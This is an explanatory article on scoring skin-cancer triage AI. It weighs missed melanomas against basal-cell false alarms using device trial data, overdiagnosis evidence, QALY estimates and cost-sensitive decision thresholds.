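# Should a missed melanoma count for more than a basal-cell false alarm when skin-cancer AI is scored?

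## Which errors can a skin-lesion triage classifier make?

Skin-cancer AI is software that uses a picture or an optical reading of a mark on the skin to estimate whether the mark is cancer. Hospitals and family doctors have begun to use it to decide which patients' lesions (abnormal patches or lumps) a dermatologist should see. A system that does this sorting, from images and sometimes patient data, is called a triage classifier. It can fail to flag a cancer, which is a miss or false negative, or it can flag a harmless lesion, which is a false alarm or false positive.

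Skin cancer is several diseases that differ greatly in danger, and one classifier has to deal with all of them. Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* that missing a melanoma should carry a higher penalty than missing another skin cancer. Few people would disagree in principle, but a score that counts only the cancers found gives every miss the same weight, and a score that counts all errors together gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a needless referral. Whether a missed melanoma should count for more than a basal-cell false alarm depends partly on which errors one has in mind, and a classifier can make more kinds of error than these two.

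### The lesions

Melanoma is a cancer of the pigment cells and the deadliest of the common skin cancers. Doctors call it in situ while it stays in the top layer of the skin, and invasive once it has grown deeper and can spread. Basal-cell carcinoma (BCC) is the most common skin cancer; it grows locally and rarely spreads. Squamous-cell carcinoma (SCC), which starts in the flat cells of the outer skin, is more dangerous than BCC but less dangerous than melanoma. The main precancer is actinic keratosis, a rough patch on sun-damaged skin that can turn into SCC.

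Most lesions that worry a doctor are moles, seborrhoeic keratoses (waxy growths that come with age), flat brown sun spots or small clusters of blood vessels, rather than any of these cancers. The main trial of DermaSensor, a handheld device that shines light into a lesion and analyses what scatters back, illustrates the mix. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the device in January 2024, and the website Innolitics reproduces the agency's summary as *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc.* (2024). Primary care doctors enrolled 1,579 lesions that they found suspicious, and every one was biopsied. Of these, 1,355 turned out to be low-risk, including 990 moles and seborrhoeic keratoses. Moles and brown keratoses can look like melanoma, warts and actinic keratoses like SCC, and enlarged oil glands and cysts like BCC.

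### Sending on and naming

Triage is a less demanding task for a classifier than diagnosis. England's National Health Service (NHS) uses DERM, a system made by Skin Analytics, on patients whom family doctors have referred urgently for suspected skin cancer. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from the body that advises the NHS on treatments and devices, describes the steps. Staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens. If DERM labels it benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with the result and advice on what to watch for. If DERM labels it cancer or precancer, a dermatologist reviews the case online and decides what to do. Only 6% of urgent referrals prove to be skin cancer, so DERM's main appeal is that it can let patients without cancer leave the urgent pathway. NICE allows this use for three years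 while the company gathers evidence, and kept that recommendation unchanged when it last reviewed the guidance in March 2026.

DERM labels lesions by type. When a lesion has features of more than one type, DERM assigns the more severe, so the label may not be the most likely one. DermaSensor outputs either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", the latter with a score from 1 to 10, and gives no diagnosis.

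A classifier can be much better at flagging cancers than at naming the exact diagnosis. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital department in the North West of England. Among lesions that went to biopsy, DERM had flagged 95.3% of the cancers. Yet it had named the exact diagnosis in only 28.6% of the 318 biopsied cases where its label reached the clinic without a human check, against 61.6% for the dermatologists. The dermatologists' sensitivity was lower than DERM's, at 88.5%, but it was calculated from the first diagnosis on the surgical request form. A dermatologist who wrote "mole" for what proved to be a melanoma was therefore counted as missing it, despite having made the correct triage decision by sending it for biopsy.

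### The errors, one by one

The standard way to lay out a classifier's errors is a confusion matrix, a table with the true conditions down the side, the classifier's outputs along the top, and a count in each cell. Barata and colleagues use one with seven diagnoses, which has 49 cells, 42 of which represent errors. If we set aside SCC and the precancers, we need only three conditions and three outputs.

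| True condition | Left alone | Flagged as BCC | Flagged as melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | miss | wrong name, still sent on | correct |
| BCC | miss | correct | wrong name, still sent on |
| Benign | correct | false alarm | false alarm |

Six cells are errors, and there are real examples of all six. Several of the cases below are doctors' mistakes, but a classifier that works from images has to judge lesions by much the same surface appearance.

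Some melanomas have little or no pigment. They make up less than 2% of melanomas, according to *Recent advances in dermoscopy* (2016), and can look like a harmless mole, a knot of blood vessels or a BCC. A classifier can therefore label such a melanoma benign, so that it is left alone, or label it BCC, in which case the patient still reaches a doctor, if perhaps more slowly. Earnshaw and colleagues found a similar error, in which DERM had labelled an invasive melanoma as actinic keratosis. The patient still reached the clinic because of that label, but might have done so much later in a service that puts keratoses at the back of the queue.

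At the same hospital, DERM classified four cancers as benign: three basal-cell carcinomas and one squamous-cell carcinoma. They were found only because a dermatologist checked the cases DERM proposed to discharge. None of the four was a melanoma, but four cases are far too few to tell us much about how DERM's misses divide between the cancers.

A classifier can also make the reverse error and label a basal-cell carcinoma as melanoma, usually because the tumour is pigmented. *Pigmented Basal Cell Carcinoma Masquerading as a Melanoma* (2019) describes three such tumours, including a black, ulcerated lump on the tip of a 74-year-old woman's nose. The patient has a cancer that needs treatment either way, so the error adds fear and urgency more than a needless procedure.

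The remaining errors involve benign lesions, which can be mistaken for BCC or melanoma. *Melanotrichoblastoma misdiagnosed as basal cell carcinoma* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 51-year-old man who had had a blue-black nodule at the corner of his eye for five decades. It looked like a BCC, and surgeons had already removed it when microscopy showed a rare benign tumour of the hair follicle. A benign lesion flagged as melanoma is often a mole, and the error may be by design. Earnshaw and colleagues give the example of a lesion that is 95% likely to be a mole and 5% likely to be a melanoma: a cautious system may label it melanoma even though that will usually be wrong.

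"Basal-cell false alarm" could thus mean the man with the nodule, who had no cancer. It could also mean a BCC flagged by a test that looks only for melanoma. Two earlier devices, MelaFind and Nevisense, were approved for melanoma alone, as Venkatesh, Kadakia and Gilbert (2024) explain in *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care*; DermaSensor covers all three major skin cancers. If a melanoma-only test flags a BCC and the scorer treats everything except melanoma as negative, the result counts as a false positive, even though the patient has learned of a real cancer. It seems perverse to call that a false alarm except for scoring purposes, and the term fits a benign lesion flagged as BCC much better.

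A missed melanoma and a basal-cell false alarm differ in both the disease and the direction of the error. Someone can believe that any miss is much worse than any false alarm while thinking all cancers should count alike, or believe that a missed melanoma is far worse than a missed basal-cell carcinoma without having a view on false alarms. A scoring rule therefore needs a separate judgement on each difference.

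### Rates, and what pooling does to them

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of benign lesions that it does not flag. Because each is calculated from only one of these groups, the rarity of cancer does not inflate it as it can inflate accuracy, the share of all outputs that are right. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app advertised as 99.8% accurate for melanoma. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

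Sensitivity and specificity depend on which lesions are tested. Earnshaw and colleagues put DERM's specificity at 21%, while NICE cites figures of 70.1% to 73.4% from two other NHS hospital trusts. The 21% figure covers only biopsied lesions. This excludes the obviously harmless ones, which probably explains much of the gap.

Pooled sensitivity is sensitivity over all skin cancers together, whatever their type. It is an average of the separate sensitivities, in which each cancer counts according to how common it is in the test set:

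pooled sensitivity = (melanoma's share of the cancers × melanoma sensitivity) + (the other cancers' share × their sensitivity)

BCCs usually outnumber melanomas, so they dominate pooled sensitivity. In the DermaSensor trial, the device flagged 214 of 224 high-risk lesions (95.5%), including 88 of 90 BCCs and 84 of 86 SCCs, but only 24 of 29 melanomas (82.8%). The other 19 lesions were highly atypical moles. Melanomas were 13% of the high-risk lesions but half of the ten misses. With so few melanomas, the uncertainty is wide, from 64.2% to 94.2%, and among patients aged 40 and over, the group the device is meant for, sensitivity for melanomas and severely atypical moles together was 90.2%. Even so, readers could not work out the melanoma figure from the pooled one. The *Multicenter prospective blinded melanoma detection study* (2023) also reports 95.5% for the same device, but that figure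 is for melanomas alone, 42 of 44, among lesions that dermatologists had already picked out as worrying.

How bad can it get? If the classifier finds every other cancer and all its misses are melanomas, melanoma sensitivity falls to

1 − (1 − pooled sensitivity) ÷ melanoma's share of the cancers

or to zero, if the formula gives a negative number. Where melanomas are a fifth of the cancers, a pooled sensitivity of 90% is compatible with a melanoma sensitivity of 50%. Where they are a twentieth, a classifier could miss every single melanoma and still report 95%. A very high pooled figure leaves less room. *Advancing skin cancer detection through deep learning and fusion of patient metadata* (2026) gives 98.75% for all skin cancers at a specificity of 80.37%, and if a fifth of those cancers were melanomas, at least 93.75% of the melanomas must have been among the finds. Nor does a gap have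 to appear. In the company's own NHS data, DERM's sensitivity was 97% for cancers in general and 95% for melanoma.

Advisers to the FDA recommended in 2022 that performance thresholds account for lesion type, giving melanoma, BCC and SCC as examples. The agency's final order in the Federal Register, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), partly adopts this approach. It requires at least 90% sensitivity for lesions with high metastatic potential (those likely to spread), or a clinical justification for lower sensitivity. The order covers devices that help trained doctors examine a lesion they already suspect, but not triage devices.

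### Two classifiers

In an invented example, two classifiers, A and B, sort the same 1,000 lesions, of which 20 are melanomas, 80 are BCCs and 900 are benign. The cancer rate is therefore 10%, between the 6% among NHS urgent referrals and the 14% in the DermaSensor trial.

| True condition | Lesions | A flags | B flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 20 | 14 | 18 |
| BCC | 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Benign | 900 | 180 | 180 |

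Classifier A misses 6 melanomas and 4 BCCs, while classifier B misses 2 melanomas and 16 BCCs. Each raises 180 false alarms, 120 for BCC and 60 for melanoma, so both have a specificity of 80% and differ only in their misses.

Classifier A has the higher pooled sensitivity, finding 90 of the 100 cancers to B's 82. It also has the higher accuracy, 81% against 80.2%, but accuracy is a poor measure here because flagging none of the 1,000 lesions would score 90%. The ranking on sensitivity depends on the type of cancer. A finds 95% of the basal-cell carcinomas to B's 80%, but only 70% of the melanomas to B's 90%.

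If the same outputs are scored as a melanoma-only test, every flag counts as a positive and every BCC as a negative. The BCCs that A found become 76 extra false positives, and B's become 64. A's specificity drops to 73.9% and B's to 75.1%, so B now leads on both sensitivity and specificity. This is not a fair basis for preferring B, because A lost its lead in specificity by finding more BCCs, which are cancers.

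B finds four more melanomas and twelve fewer BCCs than A, with the same number of false alarms. Which classifier a clinic should prefer depends on what happens to the patients whose cancers each one misses.

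## How much harm does each error do?

Choosing classifier A over B means missing four more melanomas, but probably fewer than four more deaths. Some of those patients would see the mark change and come back in time, and some would have a melanoma that was never going to spread. Choosing B means missing twelve more basal-cell carcinomas. Those would almost certainly kill nobody, though a patient could lose more of a nose or an eyelid than if the cancer had been removed earlier. To weigh these outcomes against each other and against needless biopsies, we need to know how often each happens.

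### Missed melanomas

It is too strong to say that melanomas as a group frequently kill. AIM at Melanoma's *2026 melanoma statistics* (2026) gives the American Cancer Society's estimates of 112,000 new invasive melanomas, 122,680 new melanomas in situ and 8,510 deaths in the United States this year. There is one death for every 13 invasive melanomas, or one for every 28 if the in situ tumours are included. The true risk is a little higher, because most of the people who die in 2026 were diagnosed in earlier years, when there were fewer diagnoses.

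These figures do not measure the harm of a miss, because nearly all of these patients had their tumour cut out. A missed melanoma stays in place and may grow.

Most of the danger comes from deeper tumours. Stage I melanomas are thin, and stage II melanomas are thicker or ulcerated but have not visibly spread. Stage III melanomas have reached nearby skin or lymph nodes, and those in stage IV have reached distant organs. The survival figures below come from a 2009 analysis by Balch and colleagues, whose data included 30,946 patients in stages I to III. In a review for the NHS, *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026) judge that analysis suitable for economic models because of its size, but add that it may need updating.

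| Stage at diagnosis | Alive after 5 years | Alive after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | 97% | 93% |
| Ib | 92% | 86% |
| IIa | 81% | 67% |
| IIb | 70% | 57% |
| IIc | 53% | 39% |

People with stage Ia disease die at about the same rate as other people their age, and economic models usually assume the same for melanoma in situ. Some invasive melanomas look just as harmless once removed. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes almost 1,000 patients under 44 with thin, shallow tumours, none of whom died of melanoma within seven years. But more than half of the stage IIc patients in the table died within ten years. They were diagnosed before the modern drugs for advanced melanoma arrived, so the outlook today should be better.

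People who die of melanoma often lose decades of life. *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ* (Greco, Di Guardo and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 20.4 years of life lost to metastatic melanoma, compared with 16.2 for several other cancers. It also cites an Italian analysis in which treatment cost €149 per patient for melanoma in situ and €66,950 for stage IV disease.

The harm of a delay is much harder to measure, because no doctor can ethically leave a known melanoma in place to see what happens. Economic modellers therefore rely on informed guesses. In a 2016 NHS model of an imaging device called VivaScope, 15.3% of undetected early melanomas advance by one stage each year. The modellers derived that figure by assuming that half of stage I melanomas progress within 50 months. A 2013 model of MoleMate, a handheld scanner for family doctors, used expert estimates of 10% to 20% a year.

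If a melanoma has a 15.3% chance of moving up a stage in a year, it has a 1.4% chance of doing so in one month and a 4% chance in three. At that rate, waiting a few weeks for an appointment does little harm on average, but missing a melanoma for years can do a great deal. Some melanomas grow faster than the average. One of the NHS models that Walton and colleagues describe has no in situ stage for nodular melanoma, a type that grows downwards early.

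### Melanomas that would never have done harm

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have harmed the patient. If it is common in melanoma, some misses are harmless, and some detections scored as successes harm patients by leading to unnecessary treatment.

Melanoma diagnoses have risen much faster than melanoma deaths, though the two would be expected to rise together. *Global epidemiological trends in the incidence and mortality for melanoma* reports that in England and Wales the melanoma rate rose 5.5-fold in women and 10.4-fold in men over the 43 years from 1971, while the death rate less than doubled in both. In Sweden, diagnoses have risen more than sevenfold since 1960 and deaths twofold. The analysis stops at 2014 so that new drugs for advanced disease do not affect the comparison. In the United States, *Advances in melanoma* describes a threefold rise in diagnoses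 over four decades, with mortality stable for most of that time. The rise began at about the same time as screening and public awareness campaigns.

Such trends allow a crude estimate of overdiagnosis. If deaths are a fair guide, dangerous melanoma among women in England and Wales at most doubled while diagnoses rose 5.5-fold. At least 3.5 of every 5.5 diagnoses, or 64%, would then be surplus. Published estimates use more careful versions of this reasoning, adjusting for changes in treatment and risk. *Incidence and mortality trends of primary cutaneous melanoma* cites a 2024 analysis of US registry data that put overdiagnosis in 2018 at 49.7% of melanomas in white men and 64.6% in white women. For melanoma in situ alone, the figure was 85% to 89%. Greco and colleagues report a somewhat lower Australian estimate of 67% to 76% of in situ melanomas.

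The argument's weak point is its assumption that deaths would rise if dangerous melanoma became much more common. If people developed more dangerous melanomas because they spent more time in the sun, but earlier removal saved most of the additional patients, deaths would stay flat and campaigns for early detection would deserve the credit.

Lead time is another rival explanation. Screening brings diagnoses forward, so for a while a screened population has more diagnosed cancers even if nobody is overdiagnosed. But *Increased Early Cancer Diagnosis* explains that the totals in screened and unscreened groups should eventually converge, and that deaths should fall after a lag. Forty years should be long enough for both changes to appear.

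Greco and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that early removal explains the whole gap. A large US screening programme found more thin melanomas but no drop in thick ones, which is hard to explain if the thin ones would otherwise have grown thick. People with melanoma in situ are about as old as people with invasive melanoma, or older, although they ought to be younger if in situ melanoma usually becomes invasive. In Denmark, in situ diagnoses rose by 476% in men and 357% in women between 1999 and 2019, alongside a large increase in biopsies, while deaths stayed level.

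The direction of the effect therefore seems well supported, but its size does not. A review of 28 studies, which *Trends in histological subtypes of cutaneous melanoma in the Netherlands* cites, found estimates from 29% to 60% for melanoma overall. Researchers have few unscreened populations to compare against and do not know how untreated early melanomas behave.

Part of the surplus may arise because pathologists, who decide what counts as melanoma, often disagree about lesions near the border with moles. Of the studies of this disagreement that Greco and colleagues describe, the largest found that pathologists matched the reference diagnosis for 92% of benign moles, but for only 43% of the thinnest invasive melanomas and 40% of a category that combined melanoma in situ with severely abnormal moles. In a German study, all eight experts agreed on only 10 of 73 non-invasive melanomas. So when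 a classifier is scored as missing a melanoma in situ, its output may only differ from the opinion of the pathologist who supplied the label.

Overdiagnosis lowers the average harm of a miss and raises the average harm of a flag, including flags that count as correct. Suppose that 70% of in situ melanomas would never have progressed. A classifier that misses ten of them then puts about three patients at risk, not ten. A classifier that flags all ten earns ten true positives, but about seven of the patients go through surgery, follow-up visits and a cancer diagnosis with no benefit to their health. Greco and colleagues report that patients with melanoma in situ may fear recurrence about as much as patients with invasive disease do.

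No one can yet tell which in situ melanomas are harmless, so this argument is about averages. The average harm also depends on which melanomas a classifier misses. Many may be harmless if they are mostly faint, flat lesions that resemble moles, but if they are the lumpy melanomas without pigment that resemble a wart or a blood vessel, the average harm will be much higher than the figures for early melanoma suggest.

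### Missed basal-cell carcinomas

BCC almost never kills. Rumyantseva, Sukhotko and colleagues (2025), in *Basal cell skin cancer with metastasis to subcutaneous fat*, give the usual range for metastasis as 0.0028% to 0.55% of cases. The range is wide partly because registries seldom count the disease. For example, the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* leaves both BCC and squamous-cell carcinoma out of its total of 2.1 million new cancers. Doctors have published only about 350 cases of metastatic BCC, according to *Neglected cutaneous skin malignancy*, compared with about four million new BCCs worldwide each year. Copcu and Aktas (2005), in *Simultaneous two organ metastases of the giant basal cell carcinoma*, put mortality from metastatic BCC at 50% within eight months.

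The usual harm is local. An untreated BCC can eat into cartilage, muscle or bone, and occasionally into the skull. This matters most on the face, where there is little spare tissue and damage is visible. *Focus on Basal Cell Carcinoma* lists the features that make spread more likely: years of neglect, growth along nerves, an area above 10 square centimetres, and either the morphoeic subtype, which grows like a scar, or the subtype with features of squamous-cell carcinoma.

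Delay therefore matters for BCC, but over years rather than weeks. *Neglected cutaneous skin malignancy* reports that BCCs more than 5 centimetres across come back or spread in 38.3% of cases, whereas *Association of the Depth of Invasion With Recurrence Rates* gives a five-year recurrence rate of 3.2% to 8% after surgery for BCC in general. Tumours this large are very rare. One British specialist centre saw 43 patients with them in 20 years. It is unclear whether they are ordinary BCCs that nobody treated or a more aggressive kind from the start, so we cannot tell from the 38.3% how much harm the delay itself did.

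Leaving a BCC alone is a reasonable choice for some patients. *Development of a patient decision aid* reports that US doctors treat more than 100,000 BCCs a year in people with less than a year to live, for whom surgery may well be worse than the tumour. But in *Complex Management of Basal Cell Carcinoma in a Frail Patient*, Aoki, Glick and Bartos (2024) question whether watchful waiting was right for a 75-year-old man with a degenerative brain disease and BCCs on his ear and face. They warn that tumours can grow, bleed, hurt and make people withdraw socially. They would reserve watchful waiting for patients with very limited life expectancy who can have frequent check-ups. A patient wrongly reassured by a classifier will not get those check-ups.

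Walton and colleagues found that, in the economic model that Skin Analytics, the maker of DERM, produced with a group in Exeter, an undetected BCC never grows or affects the patient's health. Each year there is a 20% chance that someone finds and treats it. Treatment costs money and leaves some patients with a scar, so a correct BCC diagnosis counts as a loss, and a test looks better value if it misses more BCCs. The model put DERM's sensitivity for BCC at 90%, against 95% for dermatologists in person, so assuming that missed BCCs are harmless favoured DERM. Walton and colleagues doubt that this assumption is clinically plausible and propose a model in which missed BCCs slowly advance and recur more often, but data for it are scarce. This matters because about 0.8% of patients would have a cancer that DERM wrongly discharges, and most of those cancers are BCCs.

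Squamous-cell carcinoma (SCC) is less dangerous than melanoma but spreads much more often than basal-cell carcinoma, in a few per cent of patients. Like basal-cell carcinoma, it can destroy tissue on the face. The company's model groups SCC with melanoma and rarer cancers as "high-risk" and applies melanoma's stage distribution to the whole group, with no evidence that the stages match. A more careful weighting would give SCC its own value.

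### False alarms

The harm from a triage classifier's false alarm depends on how much follow-up the patient goes through. Many patients will see a dermatologist, hear that the lesion is harmless and go home. In the Skin Analytics model, dermatologists correctly recognise 79.7% of benign lesions in person, which leaves about one in five for biopsy.

*Cutaneous Melanoma Systematic Diagnostic Workflows and Integrated Reflectance Confocal Microscopy* reports that surgeons in one province removed 40,832 suspicious lesions over ten years and found 3,054 melanomas, or one for every 13.4 lesions. Some clinics remove far fewer lesions per melanoma. *Melanoma Clues Beyond Dermoscopic Patterns* reports 3.6 excisions per melanoma on the trunk and 2.0 on most of the rest of the body. A low number is good only if doctors are not achieving it by waiting until melanomas are obvious, so *Proportion of Thick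 versus Thin Melanomas as a Benchmarking Tool* recommends looking at thickness as well.

Overdiagnosis makes it hard to tell how many excisions it takes to prevent harm from one melanoma. *Implementation of Total Body Photography for Skin Cancer Early Detection* reports that a British nurse-led surveillance service carried out 345 excisions and found 41 melanomas, or one for every 8.4 excisions. Of the 41, 20 were in situ and another 20 were invasive but less than 0.8 millimetres thick, so the 345 excisions found only one thicker melanoma. Some of the other 40 would no doubt have become dangerous, so the number of excisions needed to prevent harm from one melanoma lies at some unknown point between 8 and 345.

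Each excision is minor surgery. *Impact of Patient's Age and Physician's Professional Background* lists anxiety, poor wound healing, infection, nerve damage and tissue defects as possible harms. Serious complications are uncommon, but a scar on the face is permanent, and the wait for a result can be miserable.

False alarms also use money and appointments that other patients need. Walton and colleagues put the NHS cost of a first visit to a consultant at £163 and of a biopsy or excision at £257. NHS dermatology receives about 1.2 million referrals a year, and an appointment used for a harmless spot is unavailable to a patient with severe eczema or melanoma. None of the models that Walton and colleagues examined includes that effect, nor does the one they propose, so the figures below probably understate the harm of a false alarm in a service with long queues.

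### A rough cost ratio

Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, to compare different kinds of harm. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year in a state that people rate half as good counts as 0.5. None of the models that Walton and colleagues review gives a figure for the harm of each kind of error, but the numbers in them allow a rough calculation.

Take first a missed early melanoma. In the VivaScope model, 60% of the melanomas that leave doctors in doubt are in situ and 40% are stage I. Each year an undetected melanoma has a 15.3% chance of advancing and a 35% chance of discovery, so

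chance of advancing before discovery = 15.3 ÷ (15.3 + 35) ≈ 30%

The survival table gives the price of advancing. Weighted by how common each substage is, ten-year survival is about 90% for stage I and 59% for stage II, a loss of roughly 30 percentage points. The step from in situ to stage I costs only about 3 points. That gives

added risk of death = 30% × (0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 30%) ≈ 4%

If each death means 20.4 lost years of life, and people in their sixties rate their health at about 0.75 on average, the loss per death is about 15 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). The loss per missed melanoma is then 4% of 15, or 0.6 QALYs, about seven months of healthy life.

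Overdiagnosis lowers this estimate, though less than one might expect. If 70% of the in situ melanomas would never progress, the added risk of death barely changes, because in situ tumours contributed so little to it. If half of the stage I melanomas are harmless as well, the risk falls to about 2%. Economists also usually give future years less weight than present ones, and at the NHS rate of 3.5% a year, a death means losing closer to 10 QALYs than 15. With both adjustments, a missed melanoma loses 0.2 QALYs. The estimate may still be too high, because it assumes that delay causes the whole gap in survival between stages, when thick tumours may be a more aggressive kind.

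The MoleMate model implies a much higher estimate. The scanner raised sensitivity from 95.6% to 98.4%, and the modellers calculated a gain of just under 0.01 QALYs per patient. If 5% of patients had cancer, as the modellers assumed for patients seen by specialists, the scanner found about 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 patients. Finding each one would then gain about 7 QALYs, more than ten times the middle estimate. The gap arises mainly because an undetected cancer in that model can advance through every stage, with only a 10% chance of discovery each year. That seems too pessimistic for a growing, visible mark, and Walton and colleagues suggest that it may be appropriate to limit how long a cancer can stay hidden. Still, 7 QALYs is a useful upper limit, and may not be far off for a patient who lives alone and never sees a doctor.

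When a basal-cell false alarm ends in a biopsy, the patient loses 0.008 QALYs to six weeks of worry, according to the VivaScope model. In the same model, 5% of patients with a biopsy on the head or neck mind the scar enough to lose 0.016 QALYs a year for life. If 60% of the lesions are on the head or neck and the patients live another 20 years, the average loss from scarring is 0.01 QALYs per biopsy. The visit and the biopsy cost £420, which is equivalent to another 0.02 QALYs at £20,000 per QALY, the lower end of the range that NICE has long used. The total harm is about 0.04 QALYs, or about 0.01 if the dermatologist dismisses the lesion without a biopsy.

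A false melanoma alarm is probably a little worse than a false basal-cell alarm, because people fear melanoma more, but it is unclear how much worse. The company's model subtracts 0.505 from a patient's quality-of-life score while they wait for a result, whereas the MoleMate model subtracts only 0.48 for living with stage IV melanoma. For most people, waiting for a result about a mole cannot be worse than having stage IV melanoma.

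The harm from a missed BCC is the least certain figure. Suppose delay leaves one patient in ten with a worse scar or deformity, a loss of 0.02 QALYs a year for ten years, and one in a thousand with a fatal spread, a loss of 10 QALYs. The average loss is then 0.03 QALYs per missed BCC. It would be nearly 0.08 with the highest published metastasis rate, and zero or slightly less on the company's assumptions.

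| Error | Middle estimate (QALYs) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Missed early melanoma | 0.6 | 0.2 to 7 |
| Missed BCC | 0.03 | 0 to 0.08 |
| Basal-cell false alarm with biopsy | 0.04 | not estimated |
| Basal-cell false alarm, clinic visit only | 0.01 | not estimated |

On the middle estimates, a missed melanoma does as much harm as 15 basal-cell false alarms that end in biopsy, or 60 that end with a clinic visit. If one false alarm in five leads to biopsy, the ratio of harms is a little under 40. The ratio is 5 when the lowest melanoma figure is compared with a biopsied false alarm, and 700 when the highest is compared with a clinic visit. These numbers are too rough for the second digit to mean much, and patients might weigh the harms quite differently.

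Much of the disagreement comes from what each group of modellers counted. In the VivaScope model, most of the health gain comes from sparing people biopsies, since doctors were excising 67% of doubtful lesions when only 15% were melanomas. In the MoleMate model, biopsies do no harm to health, so nearly all of the benefit comes from finding cancers. Developers could therefore cite the two models to support very different classifiers.

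Choosing between A and B is easier because they raise the same number of false alarms. B does less harm if missing a melanoma is more than three times as bad as missing a BCC. By the middle estimates, it is 20 times as bad, and the ratio drops below three only if the lowest estimate for melanoma is compared with one close to the highest for BCC.

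## How does a judgement of harm become a threshold and a score?

Only the ratios between harms affect which error is better to risk, so we can set the harm of a false alarm to 1 and write m for the harm of a missed melanoma and b for the harm of a missed BCC. If one false alarm in five ends in a biopsy, the middle estimates of harm put m at about 38 and b at about 2. The worked examples use rounder figures, m = 30 and b = 3.

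A cost matrix is a table showing how much harm each decision does under each true condition. A triage classifier has only two possible decisions, so its matrix is small.

| True condition | Cost of leaving alone | Cost of flagging |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | m | 0 |
| BCC | b | 0 |
| Benign | 0 | 1 |

### A threshold for melanoma

Suppose for now that every lesion is either a melanoma or benign, and that the classifier gives one lesion a probability p of being melanoma. The sensible thing to compare is the expected cost of each decision, meaning the average harm over many lesions like this one. Leaving them alone costs m whenever one is a melanoma, which averages p × m. Flagging them costs 1 whenever one is benign, which averages 1 − p. Flagging does less harm when

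p × m > 1 − p

or, rearranged, when

p > 1 ÷ (1 + m)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. With m = 30, it is 1 in 31, or 3.2%. If every false alarm ends in a biopsy, the middle estimate of m is 15 and the threshold is 6.3%. The lowest ratio in the earlier estimates, 5, gives 16.7%, and the highest, 700, gives 0.14%.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that it can be best to act as if one class is true even when another is more probable. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Likewise, a classifier is right to flag a lesion with a 95% chance of being a mole and a 5% chance of being a melanoma if m is above 19.

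The zeros in the flagging column can mislead, because a patient whose melanoma is caught also has a biopsy, which hurts as much as a biopsy of a mole. Elkan describes a similar problem in a well-known German loan dataset. Its cost matrix assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases because it lends no money.

The remedy is to measure all harms from the same starting point. Then m is the harm of missing a melanoma minus the harm of catching it, and b is the same difference for BCC. For melanoma, if a miss has a harm of 30 and a catch has a harm of 1, m is 29 and the threshold rises only from 3.2% to 3.3%. The threshold for BCC alone changes more. If a miss has a harm of 3 and a catch has a harm of 1, b is 2 and the threshold rises from 25% to 33%. The earlier QALY estimates are already differences like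 these, because they count only the harm that delay adds.

### Two cancers at once

Once BCC is included, leaving a lesion alone can do harm in two ways, and the two expected costs add up. The classifier should flag the lesion when

m × P(melanoma) + b × P(BCC) > P(benign)

where P stands for the probability of each condition.

Suppose a lesion has a 2% chance of being melanoma, a 10% chance of being BCC and an 88% chance of being benign. The melanoma term is 30 × 0.02 = 0.60 and the BCC term is 3 × 0.10 = 0.30. Together they make 0.90, just above 0.88, so the lesion should be flagged. Neither cancer would justify this alone, because 2% is below the melanoma threshold of 3.2% and 10% is below the BCC threshold of 25%. A clinic that ran separate melanoma and BCC detectors, each with the right threshold for its disease, would not flag the lesion.

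Because the three probabilities add up to 1, we can also write the rule as

P(melanoma) ÷ 3.2% + P(BCC) ÷ 25% > 1

The lesion is 62% of the way to one threshold and 40% of the way to the other, for a total of 102%. The decision is close, and with m = 29 it would be a tie.

A single threshold on the probability of any cancer cannot reproduce this rule. A lesion with a 12% chance of BCC and no chance of melanoma should be left alone, since 0.36 is well below 0.88. But one with a 4% chance of melanoma and no chance of BCC should be flagged, although it is only a third as likely to be cancer.

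Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, note that the number of possible confusions grows with the square of the number of diagnoses, which makes it hard to set a penalty for each one. But each diagnosis has only one wrong triage decision, so scoring triage decisions for seven diagnoses takes seven penalties rather than 42. This method treats a melanoma flagged as BCC as a complete success, which is too generous if the label decides how soon someone sees the patient.

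### Why the probabilities have to be right

These rules work only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. A classifier is calibrated if, among the lesions it gives a 2% chance of melanoma, 2% are melanomas.

The AUC (area under the curve), the most common summary of a classifier's performance, cannot detect poor calibration. It is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion, so it depends only on the order of the scores. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten would not change the AUC, but a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would be told it was 4%. In skin triage, a lesion with a 20% risk of melanoma would get a score of 2% and fall below the threshold.

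Flores and colleagues explain that a classifier's probabilities need to be accurate only around the threshold. Confusing 60% with 90% makes no difference, because the classifier flags the lesion either way. Since people disagree about m, the scores should be reliable over a band of plausible thresholds, perhaps from 1% to 20%. Checking this takes a very large test set, because only about six of every 200 lesions that a calibrated classifier scores at 3% are melanomas.

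*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) plots a classifier's expected cost twice across the range of cost ratios, once with the best possible cut-off for each ratio and once with the cut-off that the ratio implies if the scores are taken as true probabilities. The gap between the two curves is the expected cost added by poor calibration.

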